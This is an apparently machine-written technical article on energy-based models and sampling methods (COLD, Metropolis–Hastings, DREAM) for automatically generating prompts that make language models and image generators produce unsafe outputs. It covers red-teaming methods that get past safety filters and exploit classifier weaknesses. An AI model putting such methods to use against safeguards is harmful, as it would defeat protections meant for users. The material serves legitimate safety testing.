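# Energy-based models for generating unsafe and failure-inducing prompts

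## How an energy function describes the set of unsafe prompts

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make a system behave unsafely, to measure and fix its weaknesses. For a language model or an image generator, the input is a prompt, the text a user types, and a failure is an unsafe answer or picture. Human testers can write such prompts. Researchers now also train language models to write them, and energy-based models are one mathematical tool for doing so.

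An energy-based model assigns a number, called the energy, to every possible prompt. A fixed formula converts these energies into probabilities, so that prompts with lower energy are more likely. A developer can assign low energy to prompts that make a system fail, then sample from the resulting distribution to build a test set. The term "energy" comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability of each state of a physical system based on that state's energy.

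The *target system* is the language model or image generator under test, together with any filters around it. A *judge*, usually a classifier, scores how unsafe each output is. A *generator* is a language model trained to write the test prompts.

### Many failing prompts, but not all of them

Developers look for unsafe prompts mainly to use them in safety fine-tuning, where they train the target system further to refuse those prompts or handle them safely. Training on fifty rewordings of one request would teach the model to refuse that request and perhaps little else. In *Active Attacks*, which presents a red-teaming method for language models, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on more varied prompts addresses a wider range of harmful behaviour and makes the model more robust to unforeseen attacks.

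Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, a method for image generators, write down the tester's ideal as a set. If $G$ is the target system and $O$ is an oracle that returns 1 for an unsafe output and 0 otherwise, the tester is after

$$A = \{x : O(G(x)) = 1\}.$$

Nobody has the oracle, because whether a picture is unsafe depends on context and culture. In practice, a judge $S$ and a threshold $\tau$ replace it, and the set becomes every prompt with $S(G(x)) \ge \tau$. Even this set cannot be found in full in practice, because only testing every prompt guarantees that nothing is missing, and the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models work with) allows about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens, each of which needs its own run of the target system.

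So Li and colleagues settle for a representative and diverse subset. They point to earlier work on image generators, where training a model to suppress a moderate number of varied unsafe prompts often disabled a much broader class of similar ones. But a "representative" test set could represent every failing prompt equally, every kind of failure equally, or failing prompts in proportion to how often users would type them. A set that does well by one of these standards can do badly by another, and whoever designs the energy function chooses between them, sometimes without noticing.

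Many earlier methods search for unsafe prompts one at a time. Li and colleagues report that P4D, which alters a seed prompt token by token, needs roughly 3,000 rounds and half an hour on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor to find a single prompt. At that rate, a thousand prompts would take 500 hours. Each search also starts with no record of what earlier ones found, so many find similar prompts. A probability distribution over all prompts avoids both problems if testers can sample from it.

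### The formula

The distribution that most of this work aims at is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\,\exp(-E(x)/T)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p_0(x)\,\exp(-E(x)/T).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the energy of prompt $x$. The *prior* $p_0(x)$ is the probability a reference language model assigns to the prompt, and it keeps the results fluent. Without it, gibberish that happens to trigger the judge would be as probable as a natural sentence with the same energy. The *temperature* $T$ sets how strongly the distribution favours the lowest energies, and the *normalising constant* $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is a *Boltzmann distribution* (also called a Gibbs distribution) weighted by a prior. Papers often use β instead of a temperature, but its meaning varies. It is $1/T$ in *DREAM* and $T$ in *Active Attacks*.

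Nobody can compute $Z$ for text, since it is a sum over all those $10^{94}$ prompts and more. Much of the machinery in this field exists to work around that fact. What remains easy is to compare two prompts, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(x')} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(x')}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{E(x')-E(x)}{T}\right).$$

In this ratio, the temperature $T$ sets how much a difference in energy changes the relative probability of two prompts. If the prompts are equally likely under the prior and their energies differ by $T$, the one with lower energy is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

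In *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) acknowledge that using an exponential to turn energies into probabilities may seem arbitrary, but note that redefining the energy can yield other distributions, at least approximately. They also warn that energies are uncalibrated and have arbitrary units. A designer who adds two energy terms, as Li and colleagues do with one for harm and one for variety, therefore has to choose their relative weight, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

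Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, offer a better reason for the exponential. Suppose a developer wants prompts whose judge scores average some chosen value and otherwise wants to disturb the prior as little as possible. To measure the disturbance they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

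which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Among all distributions that meet the required average, the one with the smallest divergence from the prior has the exponential form above, and the required average determines $T$. Their framework also covers requirements on the whole collection of texts. In their running example every text must be about sports and half of the texts must mention a female character. A tester could in principle ask in the same way for fixed shares of each category of failure.

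If the requirement is a plain yes or no, a binary function $b(x)$ replaces the exponential, with $b(x) = 1$ for prompts that cause a failure and 0 for the rest. The target becomes $p_0(x)\,b(x)/Z$, which is the prior restricted to the failing set. With an energy, prompts that nearly cause a failure also keep some probability, which lets a training procedure progress gradually toward the failing set.

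### Four prompts

Take a world with only four prompts, A to D, a flat prior, and energy equal to minus the judge's score. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Prompt | Judge score | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.007 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.0002 | below 10⁻¹⁷ |

At $T = 1$, about one sample in seven is D, which is harmless and therefore wastes a test. At $T = 0.1$, D almost never appears, while B and C each still make up about a fifth of the samples. At $T = 0.02$, nearly every sample is A, and a test set of 100 prompts would contain B less than once on average. A and B differ by only 0.1 in judge score, but at this temperature that gap makes A 148 times as likely as B. If the gap is noise in the judge's scores, the test set will be nearly all A because of that noise.

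Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a generator to maximise its average score, has no temperature. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible generator under this objective puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among several only if they tie for first place. Here, it would produce A every time. Korbak and colleagues stress that better exploration does not help, since even a learner that had tried every text would still do best by producing only one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure towards a few outcomes to the objective itself. This result is usually called *mode collapse*, where a mode is a region of high probability, or in this setting a kind of prompt.

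The toy world is misleading because its failures outnumber its harmless prompts. Suppose instead that one prompt in a million drawn from the prior scores 0.9 and all the others score 0.1. At $T = 0.1$ the formula multiplies the odds of a failing prompt by $e^8$, about 3,000, and failures still make up only 0.3% of the distribution. At $T = 0.05$ the factor is about nine million and their share is 90%. The temperature therefore has to be low enough for failures to outweigh the far more numerous harmless prompts, but lowering it also exaggerates small differences among the failures. The theory doesn't specify how to balance these effects, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on settings of this kind.

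### Learned energies and designed energies

In classical energy-based modelling, training produces the energy function. LeCun and colleagues describe this as shaping a surface. Training lowers the energy of the correct answers in a dataset and raises the energy of wrong ones, especially the wrong answer that currently has the lowest energy.

For the probabilistic case Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, give the exact rule. With the temperature absorbed into an energy $E_\theta$ that has adjustable parameters $\theta$, the gradient that makes an observed example $x$ more probable is

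$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = -\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x) + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x')\right].$$

The first term lowers the energy of the example. The second, which comes from $Z$, raises the energy of inputs to which the model currently assigns high probability. Estimating it requires samples from the model, which take a lot of computation to draw. *Contrastive divergence* reduces this computation by starting a random walk at the training example and stopping after a few steps, but this biases the gradient. *Noise-contrastive estimation* avoids the walk by mixing the data with noise from a known distribution and training the model to tell the two apart, treating $Z$ as another parameter to learn.

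All of this requires a tester to have a representative sample of the prompts that make the particular target system fail. Li and colleagues observe that no such dataset exists. Collecting one would already involve doing much of the red teaming.

Most red-teaming work therefore builds the energy from a judge, keeps it fixed, and trains the generator instead. Yun and colleagues, for instance, run the prompt through the target language model and use a safety classifier to estimate the probability that the response is harmful. They average this probability over responses, because the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe ones, and the energy is minus that average. During training, the average can only be estimated from a sample of responses, so the energy is noisy.

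According to Korbak and colleagues, such a project can go wrong because the target distribution fails to express what the designer wanted or because the generator approximates that distribution badly. If the target is wrong, even a generator that matches it perfectly can produce a poor test set. With a designed energy, a wrong target usually comes from a flaw in the judge. If the judge gives a low score to an unsafe output, the corresponding prompt has high energy, and training the generator better will not bring that prompt into the test set. A learned energy would instead have the gaps of its dataset.

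### Getting samples

An energy function does not generate prompts by itself. It defines the distribution $p^*$ unambiguously, but we cannot sample from $p^*$ directly, even if $Z$ is known. Khalifa and colleagues call this a gap between representation and exploitation.

One way to draw prompts from $p^*$ is to run a sampling procedure on the energy for every prompt. The simplest procedure draws prompts from the prior and discards those that do not make the target system fail. In the one-in-a-million case above, this takes about a million runs of the target system for each prompt kept. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods are less wasteful. They start from some text and change it step by step, and the probability of ending at a given text approaches $p^*$ as the number of steps grows. Langevin dynamics is one such method, which moves down the slope of the energy while adding random noise. Khalifa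 and colleagues object that the guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely many steps, that in practice it can be very hard to tell whether a chain has run long enough, and that sampling can be extremely slow.

The other way is to train a generator once to write prompts with roughly the probabilities $p^*$ assigns. Nearly all the computation then happens during training, and producing a thousand prompts afterwards takes no more computation than generating a thousand short texts. Both *DREAM* and *Active Attacks* do this. However, the generator only approximates $p^*$. Korbak and colleagues point out that $p^*$ may lie outside the family of distributions a language model can represent, and training may stop well short of the best member of that family.

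### What the generator's training minimises

Write $p$ for the generator's distribution. A natural aim is to make $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p^*)$ small, and although $p^*$ contains the unknown $Z$, this turns out to do no harm. Substituting the formula for $p^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p^*) = \sum_x p(x)\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} + \frac{E(x)}{T} + \log Z\right],$$

and multiplying by $T$,

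$$T\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[E(x)] + T\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p_0) + T\log Z.$$

The last term does not depend on the generator, so training can ignore it. The remaining objective is the average energy of the generated prompts plus $T$ times the generator's divergence from the prior. With a flat prior, that divergence equals a constant minus the *entropy* $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, which measures how spread out the generator's distribution is. The objective then becomes, up to a constant, average energy minus $T$ times entropy. *DREAM* starts from this flat-prior form, while *Active Attacks* keeps the prior.

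Reversing the sign of this expression and replacing minus the energy with a reward gives the objective of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. This is the standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots. Korbak and colleagues' paper centres on this equivalence, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof that includes the temperature. Anyone who trains a red-teaming generator with such a penalty is therefore already aiming for a Boltzmann distribution, even if they don't describe it in terms of energy.

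Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning with the penalty works because it minimises the divergence, not because it maximises reward. They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, and that Khalifa and colleagues' method, which minimises a divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, works about as well as the penalised version. For red teaming, this means that several different training procedures can share one target. The GFlowNet methods, for example, train a generator towards the same $p^*$ with a squared-error loss called trajectory balance.

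The four prompts show how the two terms trade off. At $T = 0.1$ three possible generators compare as follows, and lower is better:

| Generator | Average energy | Entropy | Energy − T × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.900 | 0 | −0.900 |
| A, B and C equally often | −0.833 | 1.099 | −0.943 |
| The Boltzmann distribution | −0.857 | 0.977 | −0.955 |

The Boltzmann distribution necessarily ranks first. The generator that produces only A misses two of the three failing prompts, yet it ranks last by only 0.055, about half the difference in judge score between A and B.

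### Missed modes and the direction of the divergence

The margin in that table is small because KL divergence is not symmetric and the objective uses the *reverse* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel p^*)$. The generator's own probability weights every term, so a prompt that it never writes contributes nothing, however probable that prompt is under the target. Omitting prompts still carries a penalty, because the missing probability has to go to other prompts, some of which then exceed their target probability. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, therefore goes a little too far in concluding that a model can collapse to a single mode without penalty. If a generator omits prompts that hold a share $m$ of the target's probability and reproduces the rest in the right proportions, the divergence is exactly $-\log(1-m)$. The training objective multiplies this by $T$, so at $T = 0.1$,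 losing half of the target distribution is about as bad as a fall of 0.07 in the average judge score. Ordinary noise in training could easily hide a penalty of that size.

The *forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p^* \parallel p)$, weights the terms by the target's probability instead. It is infinite if any prompt has positive probability under the target and zero under the generator. Language models rarely give a text exactly zero probability, so in practice the penalty is large but finite. If the generator's probability for B fell to one in a million at $T = 0.1$, that prompt would add 2.6 to the forward divergence and almost nothing to the reverse one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the usual terms for these tendencies, *mode seeking* for reverse KL and *mode covering* for forward KL.

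*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) works through a standard example in detail, in which a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two separate peaks. Minimizing forward KL gives a wide curve centred between the peaks. It covers both peaks but also the valley between them, so a tester sampling from it would get many prompts that do not make the system fail. Minimizing reverse KL gives a narrow curve that covers one peak and misses the other.

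Forward KL seems the obvious choice for coverage, but most methods avoid it because it requires an average over samples from $p^*$, which are unavailable, whereas reverse KL needs only the generator's own samples, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes. Khalifa and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They draw texts from a distribution $q$ that they can sample, weight each text $x$ by the ratio of its unnormalised target probability to $q(x)$, and train the generator on the weighted texts. Whenever the generator gets closer to the target than $q$ is, it replaces $q$. This works as long as $q$ sometimes produces the texts that matter. When failures are rare and $q$ starts as an ordinary language model, almost every weight is close to zero, so training depends on a few samples. Even with forward KL, a kind of failure that never appears in the samples has no effect on training.

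The direction of the divergence also does not fully explain mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the familiar contrast between mode-seeking and mode-covering does not carry over neatly to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the reward, reference model and penalty strength together fix a target that may itself be concentrated. The formula supports their argument. B and C have the same judge score, so the ratio of their probabilities is the ratio of their priors. If the reference model assigns B a hundred times the probability of C, B is a hundred times as likely under $p^*$ at every temperature, and a generator that reproduces $p^*$ exactly will hardly ever write C.

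The optimum of the penalised objective can give an option so little probability that the generator rarely produces it, as with B, which has probability 0.007 at $T = 0.02$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every option some probability if the prior does, and it concludes that the generator cannot collapse. The proof does not rule out probabilities as small as B's, and it applies only to the optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

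Papers mostly summarize their results with two numbers. The *attack success rate* is the share of generated prompts whose output the judge calls unsafe. *Pairwise similarity* is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings (vectors that encode meaning) of the prompts in a set, and lower values mean more variety. A generator that only wrote A would have a success rate of 100% and a similarity of 1, the worst possible value. A generator that alternated between A and B would have a lower similarity and the same success rate, but it would still miss C.

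## Sampling text directly from an energy function

A developer can sample text from an energy function without a trained generator by starting with some text and changing it step by step. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) did this with an ordinary language model, GPT2-XL, and no further training. Its tasks were unrelated to safety. One was to write the sentence between the opening and closing sentences of a short story. Language models write from left to right, so they have trouble taking an ending into account before they reach it, but an energy function can score the whole sentence against both of its neighbours.

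### Several constraints in one energy

Qin and colleagues give each requirement a function $f_i$ that is higher when a text $x$ meets it better, and add these up with weights $\lambda_i$:

$$E(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i f_i(x).$$

The printed formulas for individual tasks omit the minus sign, apparently by mistake. For the missing sentence, the terms measure how fluently it follows the opening, how fluent it is under a right-to-left language model that starts from the ending, how probable it makes the ending, and how many keywords it shares with the ending. The fluency terms act as a prior. A tester could add a judge's score as another term.

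The terms conflict with one another. When Qin and colleagues removed the keyword term, human ratings of grammar rose from 4.17 to 4.54 out of 5, while ratings of the story's overall coherence fell from 2.83 to 2.69. They chose the terms' weights by testing them on a development set.

### From tokens to continuous scores and back

Langevin dynamics uses the slope of the energy, which is undefined for discrete tokens because there are no values between one token and another. COLD therefore replaces each token with a list of real-valued scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, such as 70% "shoes" and 30% "boots". The language model's input for this *soft token* is the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

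The scores start from the language model's own most likely continuation. Writing $s$ for all of them together, each step is

$$s^{(n+1)} = s^{(n)} - \eta\,\nabla E(s^{(n)}) + \varepsilon^{(n)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon^{(n)}$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term moves the scores downhill in energy, and the noise moves them at random. Qin and colleagues ran 2,000 steps with $\eta = 0.1$.

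To produce text from the soft scores, the procedure takes the language model's $k$ most likely next tokens at each position and picks the one with the highest soft score. Taking the highest-scoring token without this restriction would often give clumsy text. The experiments used $k = 2$ or $k = 5$, and for some tasks the candidate tokens also included the required keywords. With $k = 100$, the grammar rating fell from 4.38 to 3.80. Finally, Qin and colleagues generated 16 or 32 candidates for each story and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model (lower means more fluent).

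On the missing-sentence task, raters gave COLD 2.96 out of 5 for overall coherence, compared with 2.87 for DeLorean, an earlier gradient-based method, and 2.70 for plain left-to-right writing. The lead over DeLorean is small, given that the test used 200 examples, had no error bars, and showed only fair agreement between raters. In a second task, rewriting a story's ending to fit a changed premise, COLD scored 2.12 out of 3 for coherence and DeLorean scored 1.92, while the two were level on preserving the original ending. The last task was to write a sentence containing given words. COLD included 94.5% of the words, compared with 91.0% for NeuroLogic, a search method built for this task. However, COLD's sentences were less fluent, both in raters' judgment and by perplexity, which was 55 for COLD and 29 for NeuroLogic.

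### What the noise does

Without the noise, the update is gradient descent, and the scores settle at a low point of the energy. Noise of the right size keeps them moving, so they visit each region in proportion to its Boltzmann probability. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) gives the standard rule for temperature 1, which is noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a general temperature $T$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\eta T}$.

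For example, if a single number $s$ has energy $s^2/2$, its Boltzmann distribution at $T = 1$ is a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$ multiplies $s$ by 0.9 at each step, so $s$ converges to zero. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$ at each step makes the chain settle into a bell curve with standard deviation 1.026, slightly too wide because the steps are finite.

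COLD does not keep its noise at that level. Reading Qin and colleagues' σ as a standard deviation, and turning the rule around to get $T = \sigma^2/2\eta$, their schedule implies these temperatures:

| From step | Noise σ | Implied T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1,500 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

In the one-number example, the samples have a standard deviation of 0.023 after the last stage, while the target distribution has a standard deviation of 1. Qin and colleagues describe the schedule as a transition from exploration to optimisation, which is consistent with this narrow spread. They also cite a theorem that the procedure converges to the stated distribution, but the theorem requires the step size to shrink as well, and theirs stays at 0.1. The strong early noise can still lead separate runs to different low-energy regions,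 but nothing ensures that they reach each region as often as they would under the Boltzmann distribution.

### Optimising a prompt instead

Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, also follow a gradient from a score back to a text, but they look for minima of the score. The prompt is a table of probabilities over the vocabulary at six positions, and the Gumbel softmax draws an approximate, differentiable sample from it. The target system, a two-billion-parameter LaMDA model, answers this soft prompt in soft tokens, and a safety classifier scores the answer. The gradient flows back through the classifier and the target to the table, while the weights of both models stay fixed. One variant adds a *realism loss*, which penalises prompts to which a language model assigns low probability.

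This method also uses randomness, but only to estimate the average safety score. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the objective has no entropy term, so its optimum is a single prompt or several that tie. Variety comes from running the method 200 times with different random seeds.

With a larger classifier as judge, 86% of the prompts from the realism variant were distinct and led to an unsafe answer, compared with 11% for the reinforcement-learning method of Perez and colleagues (2022) and 3% for a sample of human-written prompts. That classifier scored the prompt and answer together, and Wichers and colleagues report that it tends to rate an answer as more unsafe when the prompt is toxic. Scoring only the answer is more reliable and gave 62% for the realism variant and 12% for the reinforcement-learning method. The realism variant's prompts also overlapped less in wording than the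 reinforcement-learning prompts, but they were much less coherent, with a rating of 2.29 out of 5 compared with 5.00.

The optimisation also exploited weaknesses in the classifier it trained against. The basic variant, without the realism loss, succeeded 71% of the time when scored by that classifier and 33% when scored by the independent one. Half of the realism variant's prompts came out in German until Wichers and colleagues removed German tokens from the vocabulary. They suspect that the classifier, trained mostly on English, mislabelled harmless German answers as unsafe.

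Pynadath and Zhang (2025) note in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* that Guo and colleagues (2024) have used energy functions like COLD's in jailbreak research.

### Whether the samples follow the stated distribution

A sampler can produce some low-energy texts without drawing from $p^*$. Its samples may then contain different kinds of failure in the wrong proportions, so the test set will not represent the distribution that the energy function defines. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) call a sampler *faithful* if its distribution approaches the target as the number of steps grows, and they show that COLD and two later gradient-based samplers are not faithful.

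COLD's main problem is its relaxation of text into soft sequences. The formula for the weights looks the same as in the Boltzmann distribution over real texts, but that distribution is normalized by a sum over token sequences, while COLD's is normalized by an integral over all soft sequences, nearly all of which correspond to no text. Du and colleagues point out that the two distributions can differ drastically or even be unrelated. A high probability for a region of soft sequences therefore does not tell us how probable the nearby real texts are.

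The fluency term shows how far apart they can be. For a soft sequence it is

$$f(s) = \sum_t \sum_v p_0(v \mid s_{<t})\,\log \mathrm{softmax}(s_t)_v,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $p_0$ is the language model's prediction. This is highest when the soft token reproduces the model's whole prediction, including its uncertainty. If the model expects "shoes" and "boots" equally, an even mixture scores best. As the soft token approaches pure "shoes", the logarithm for "boots" goes to minus infinity and the energy to plus infinity. Real text therefore lies at the worst points of the relaxed energy, and the top-$k$ step that produces it belongs to no distribution that the energy defines.

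MuCoLa (Kumar and colleagues, 2022) moves between real texts by taking a Langevin step and then jumping to the nearest token embeddings. Du and colleagues object that it uses only the energy's gradients at these texts. Two energy functions can have identical gradients at every real text but assign the texts different energies, and MuCoLa would sample the same way from both.

Du and colleagues measured the error on a toy language with two words, in which every text is five words long and all 32 probabilities can be computed exactly. COLD's distribution was far from the target, while MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but was never correct. They tested COLD only on this toy language, and in a simplified form, so its error on real language remains unmeasured. On GPT-2, they compared the average energy of MuCoLa's samples with that of texts drawn directly from the model, and MuCoLa's average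 settled at the wrong level.

### Accepting and rejecting steps

The standard repair is the Metropolis–Hastings correction. From the current text $x$, any procedure at all may propose a new text $x'$, with probability $q(x' \mid x)$. The chain moves to $x'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p^*(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{p^*(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays at $x$ and counts it again. Only a ratio of target probabilities appears, so $Z$ cancels. The $q$ terms compensate for proposals that favour one direction.

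Suppose the chain runs on the four prompts A to D at $T = 0.1$, and each proposal picks one of the other three with equal probability. The chain accepts every proposed move from B to A but only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of those from A to B. In the long run it spends $e$ times as long at A as at B, as the Boltzmann distribution requires. The same acceptance rule removes the excess width in the one-number example, whatever the step size.

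Applying the correction to MuCoLa is impractical because its proposal probabilities are integrals over irregular regions of the embedding space. Du and colleagues found that the available algorithms for computing them barely work beyond 100 dimensions, and embeddings have around a thousand. Taking very small steps without the correction doesn't solve the problem either. For their own sampler with quadratic energies, they prove that the error vanishes as the step size shrinks, but the *mixing time*, the number of steps needed to get close to the final distribution, grows exponentially.

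They therefore compute the proposal over real tokens from the start:

$$q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla E(x)^{\top}(x'-x) - \tfrac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert x'-x\rVert_p^p\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the texts' embeddings, and $E$ includes the prior. The first term uses the gradient to estimate how much a substitution would lower the energy. The second penalises distant substitutions, for which that estimate is poor, and $\alpha$ acts as a step size. Because the formula gives an ordinary list of probabilities, the correction is easy to apply. A hybrid version later switches to changing one word at a time.

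Du and colleagues tested these samplers by generating restaurant descriptions, each meant to be about one of seven types of food. They generated 140 texts with each method and used a separate classifier to check whether each text matched the requested type. SVS, in the table below, is another gradient-based sampler. It samples from the distribution the energy function defines only under an assumption about embeddings that real language models violate.

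| Method | Right food type | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 0.12 | 5.10 | 0.67 |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.09 | 0.51 |
| SVS | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.49 |
| Corrected sampler | 0.96 | 6.82 | 0.78 |
| Corrected hybrid | 0.99 | 5.17 | 0.68 |

The comparison is not quite even, because the samplers targeted different distributions. The classifier's weight in the energy was 2.0 for MuCoLa, 1.5 for SVS and 1.25 for the corrected samplers. A lower weight favours fluency but should make the right food type less likely, yet the corrected samplers still led on that measure. Du and colleagues say that faithful samplers need not produce better text, since an unfaithful one may have useful biases.

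### Slow chains

A chain corrected with Metropolis–Hastings can still explore slowly. Du and colleagues found that as the text in their experiments became coherent, the sampler proposed changing at most one word at a time. Moving from one kind of prompt to another usually takes several changes, and the intermediate texts may have high energy. Mix-and-Match, a discrete sampler that uses Metropolis–Hastings, did poorly on Qin and colleagues' story-rewriting task. They think the sampler got stuck near the original ending, and that COLD's continuous moves explored more widely. A tester who runs one corrected chain for a limited time may therefore collect many variants of a single failure.

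Proposals that change more of the text at once can help. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) describes a sampler that keeps the beginning of a text up to a random point and has a language model rewrite the rest. If the prior does the rewriting, it cancels from the acceptance ratio, and the acceptance probability becomes $\min\{1, \exp((E(x)-E(x'))/T)\}$. This sampler would suit red teaming in one respect, because it needs only a judge's score for each new prompt. Wichers and colleagues' method needs gradients through the target system, so it cannot test a model available only through an API.

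But failures are rare. Suppose the chain has reached a prompt with a judge score of 0.9, nearly every rewrite scores 0.1, and $T = 0.05$. The chain accepts a rewrite that scores 0.1 about once in nine million proposals, and each proposal requires running the target system. The acceptance rule also assumes exact energies, but energies computed from a judge's scores are noisy.

*Replica exchange* helps samplers move between isolated modes by running chains at different temperatures and occasionally swapping their states. The swaps let the cold chain explore modes that the hot chain has reached. *Exploring Non-Convex Discrete Energy Landscapes* (2025) combines this method with a discrete version of Langevin dynamics.

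### Discrete samplers since COLD

Recent methods mostly avoid soft tokens. Pynadath and Zhang argue that small continuous updates rarely change any token, and they alternate between two sequences instead. Their method uses gradients of the constraint to propose a token for each position, and the language model then rewrites the text from left to right with a penalty on tokens far from the proposed ones. When the text had to include given keywords, the method's perplexity was 23, compared with 242 for COLD and 475 for MuCoLa. When it had to avoid toxic continuations, an outside classifier flagged 6.8% of the method's texts and 10.2% of COLD's.

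These texts are better, but they are not faithful samples, because the method approximates one of the two distributions it alternates between, takes the highest-scoring token where it should draw one at random, and returns the best text of the run.

Work on reasoning has meanwhile returned to Metropolis–Hastings. The target is usually a language model's own distribution raised to a power $\alpha > 1$, which is a Boltzmann distribution with energy $-\log p_0(x)$, a flat prior and temperature $1/\alpha$. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) explains that lowering the temperature of each next token does not give the same result, because it sharpens each choice separately instead of sharpening the distribution over whole texts. A tester who wants to steer a model towards failing prompts one token at a time has the same problem, since the right probability for the next token depends on every possible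 continuation. *PreSTO* (2026) describes a sampler that adds a block of tokens, then refines the text with several Metropolis–Hastings steps before adding the next block.

*Leveraging Pretrained Language Models as Energy Functions for Glauber Dynamics Text Diffusion* (2026) revises single tokens, using pretrained models to supply the energy. The theory is less advanced. *Adjusted Scores for Discrete Langevin Algorithms* (2026) improves discrete Langevin methods for binary variables, but a token can take tens of thousands of values.

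### The cost of a chain for every prompt

COLD took 33.6 seconds per sample with GPT2-XL on an Nvidia Quadro GV100 GPU. At that rate, a thousand samples would take over nine hours, and generating 32 candidates for each sample and keeping the best would take about 12 days. COLD's energy function did not involve a target system, but in red teaming every step would also need a response from the target and a score from the judge. A thousand chains of 2,000 steps would therefore require two million runs of the target.

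Wichers and colleagues' method takes three to five minutes per prompt on Google's TPU chips, or 50 to 83 hours for a thousand prompts. Finding good settings first took 500 to 1,000 trial runs. The reinforcement-learning generator they compared it with needed only one training run, which took about two hours on a larger set of chips. But when they drew 400 prompts from that generator instead of 200, the number of distinct successes rose only from 22 to 24, because most of the additional prompts were repeats.

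## DREAM: learning the distribution of unsafe prompts for image generators

*DREAM* moves most of this computation into training a prompt generator. Li and colleagues train a language model against one particular image generator for about 12 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. The trained model then takes about five minutes to write more than 1,000 prompts that make that image generator fail. Li and colleagues describe the method as based on energy-based modelling. The paper's December 2025 version includes the review from its acceptance to the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

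DREAM is meant for developers testing their own systems. It only requires submitting prompts and collecting the returned images, so the tested system can include any filters around the image generator.

### Methods that search one prompt at a time

Li and colleagues argue that earlier automated methods are poorly designed for finding the representative and diverse subset they want. They reduce those methods to a single loop that changes a seed prompt, scores the resulting image, and repeats until the score passes a threshold or the steps run out. The loop then starts again from another seed.

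The four main baselines in DREAM's experiments all follow this loop. P4D and MMA-Diffusion replace individual tokens, guided by gradients from inside the image generator. FLIRT uses a language model to rewrite the whole prompt, and JailFuzzer uses several language and vision-language models to do the same. Li and colleagues object that token replacement rarely produces prompts far from the seed, while the rewriting methods rely on heuristics that are not guaranteed to converge.

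Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) raise other objections to these methods in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*. P4D and MMA-Diffusion need access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't provide. FLIRT starts from overtly harmful seeds, which limits its ability to find prompts that look innocent.

Other work on image generators also trains a language model. *AutoPrompt* (2025) uses an alternating training scheme, and *GenBreak* (2025) combines fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. DREAM instead defines a target distribution and trains its language model towards it. In *JANUS*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) start from the same divergence and energy as DREAM, but criticise trained prompt generators with tens of billions of parameters for using too much computation.

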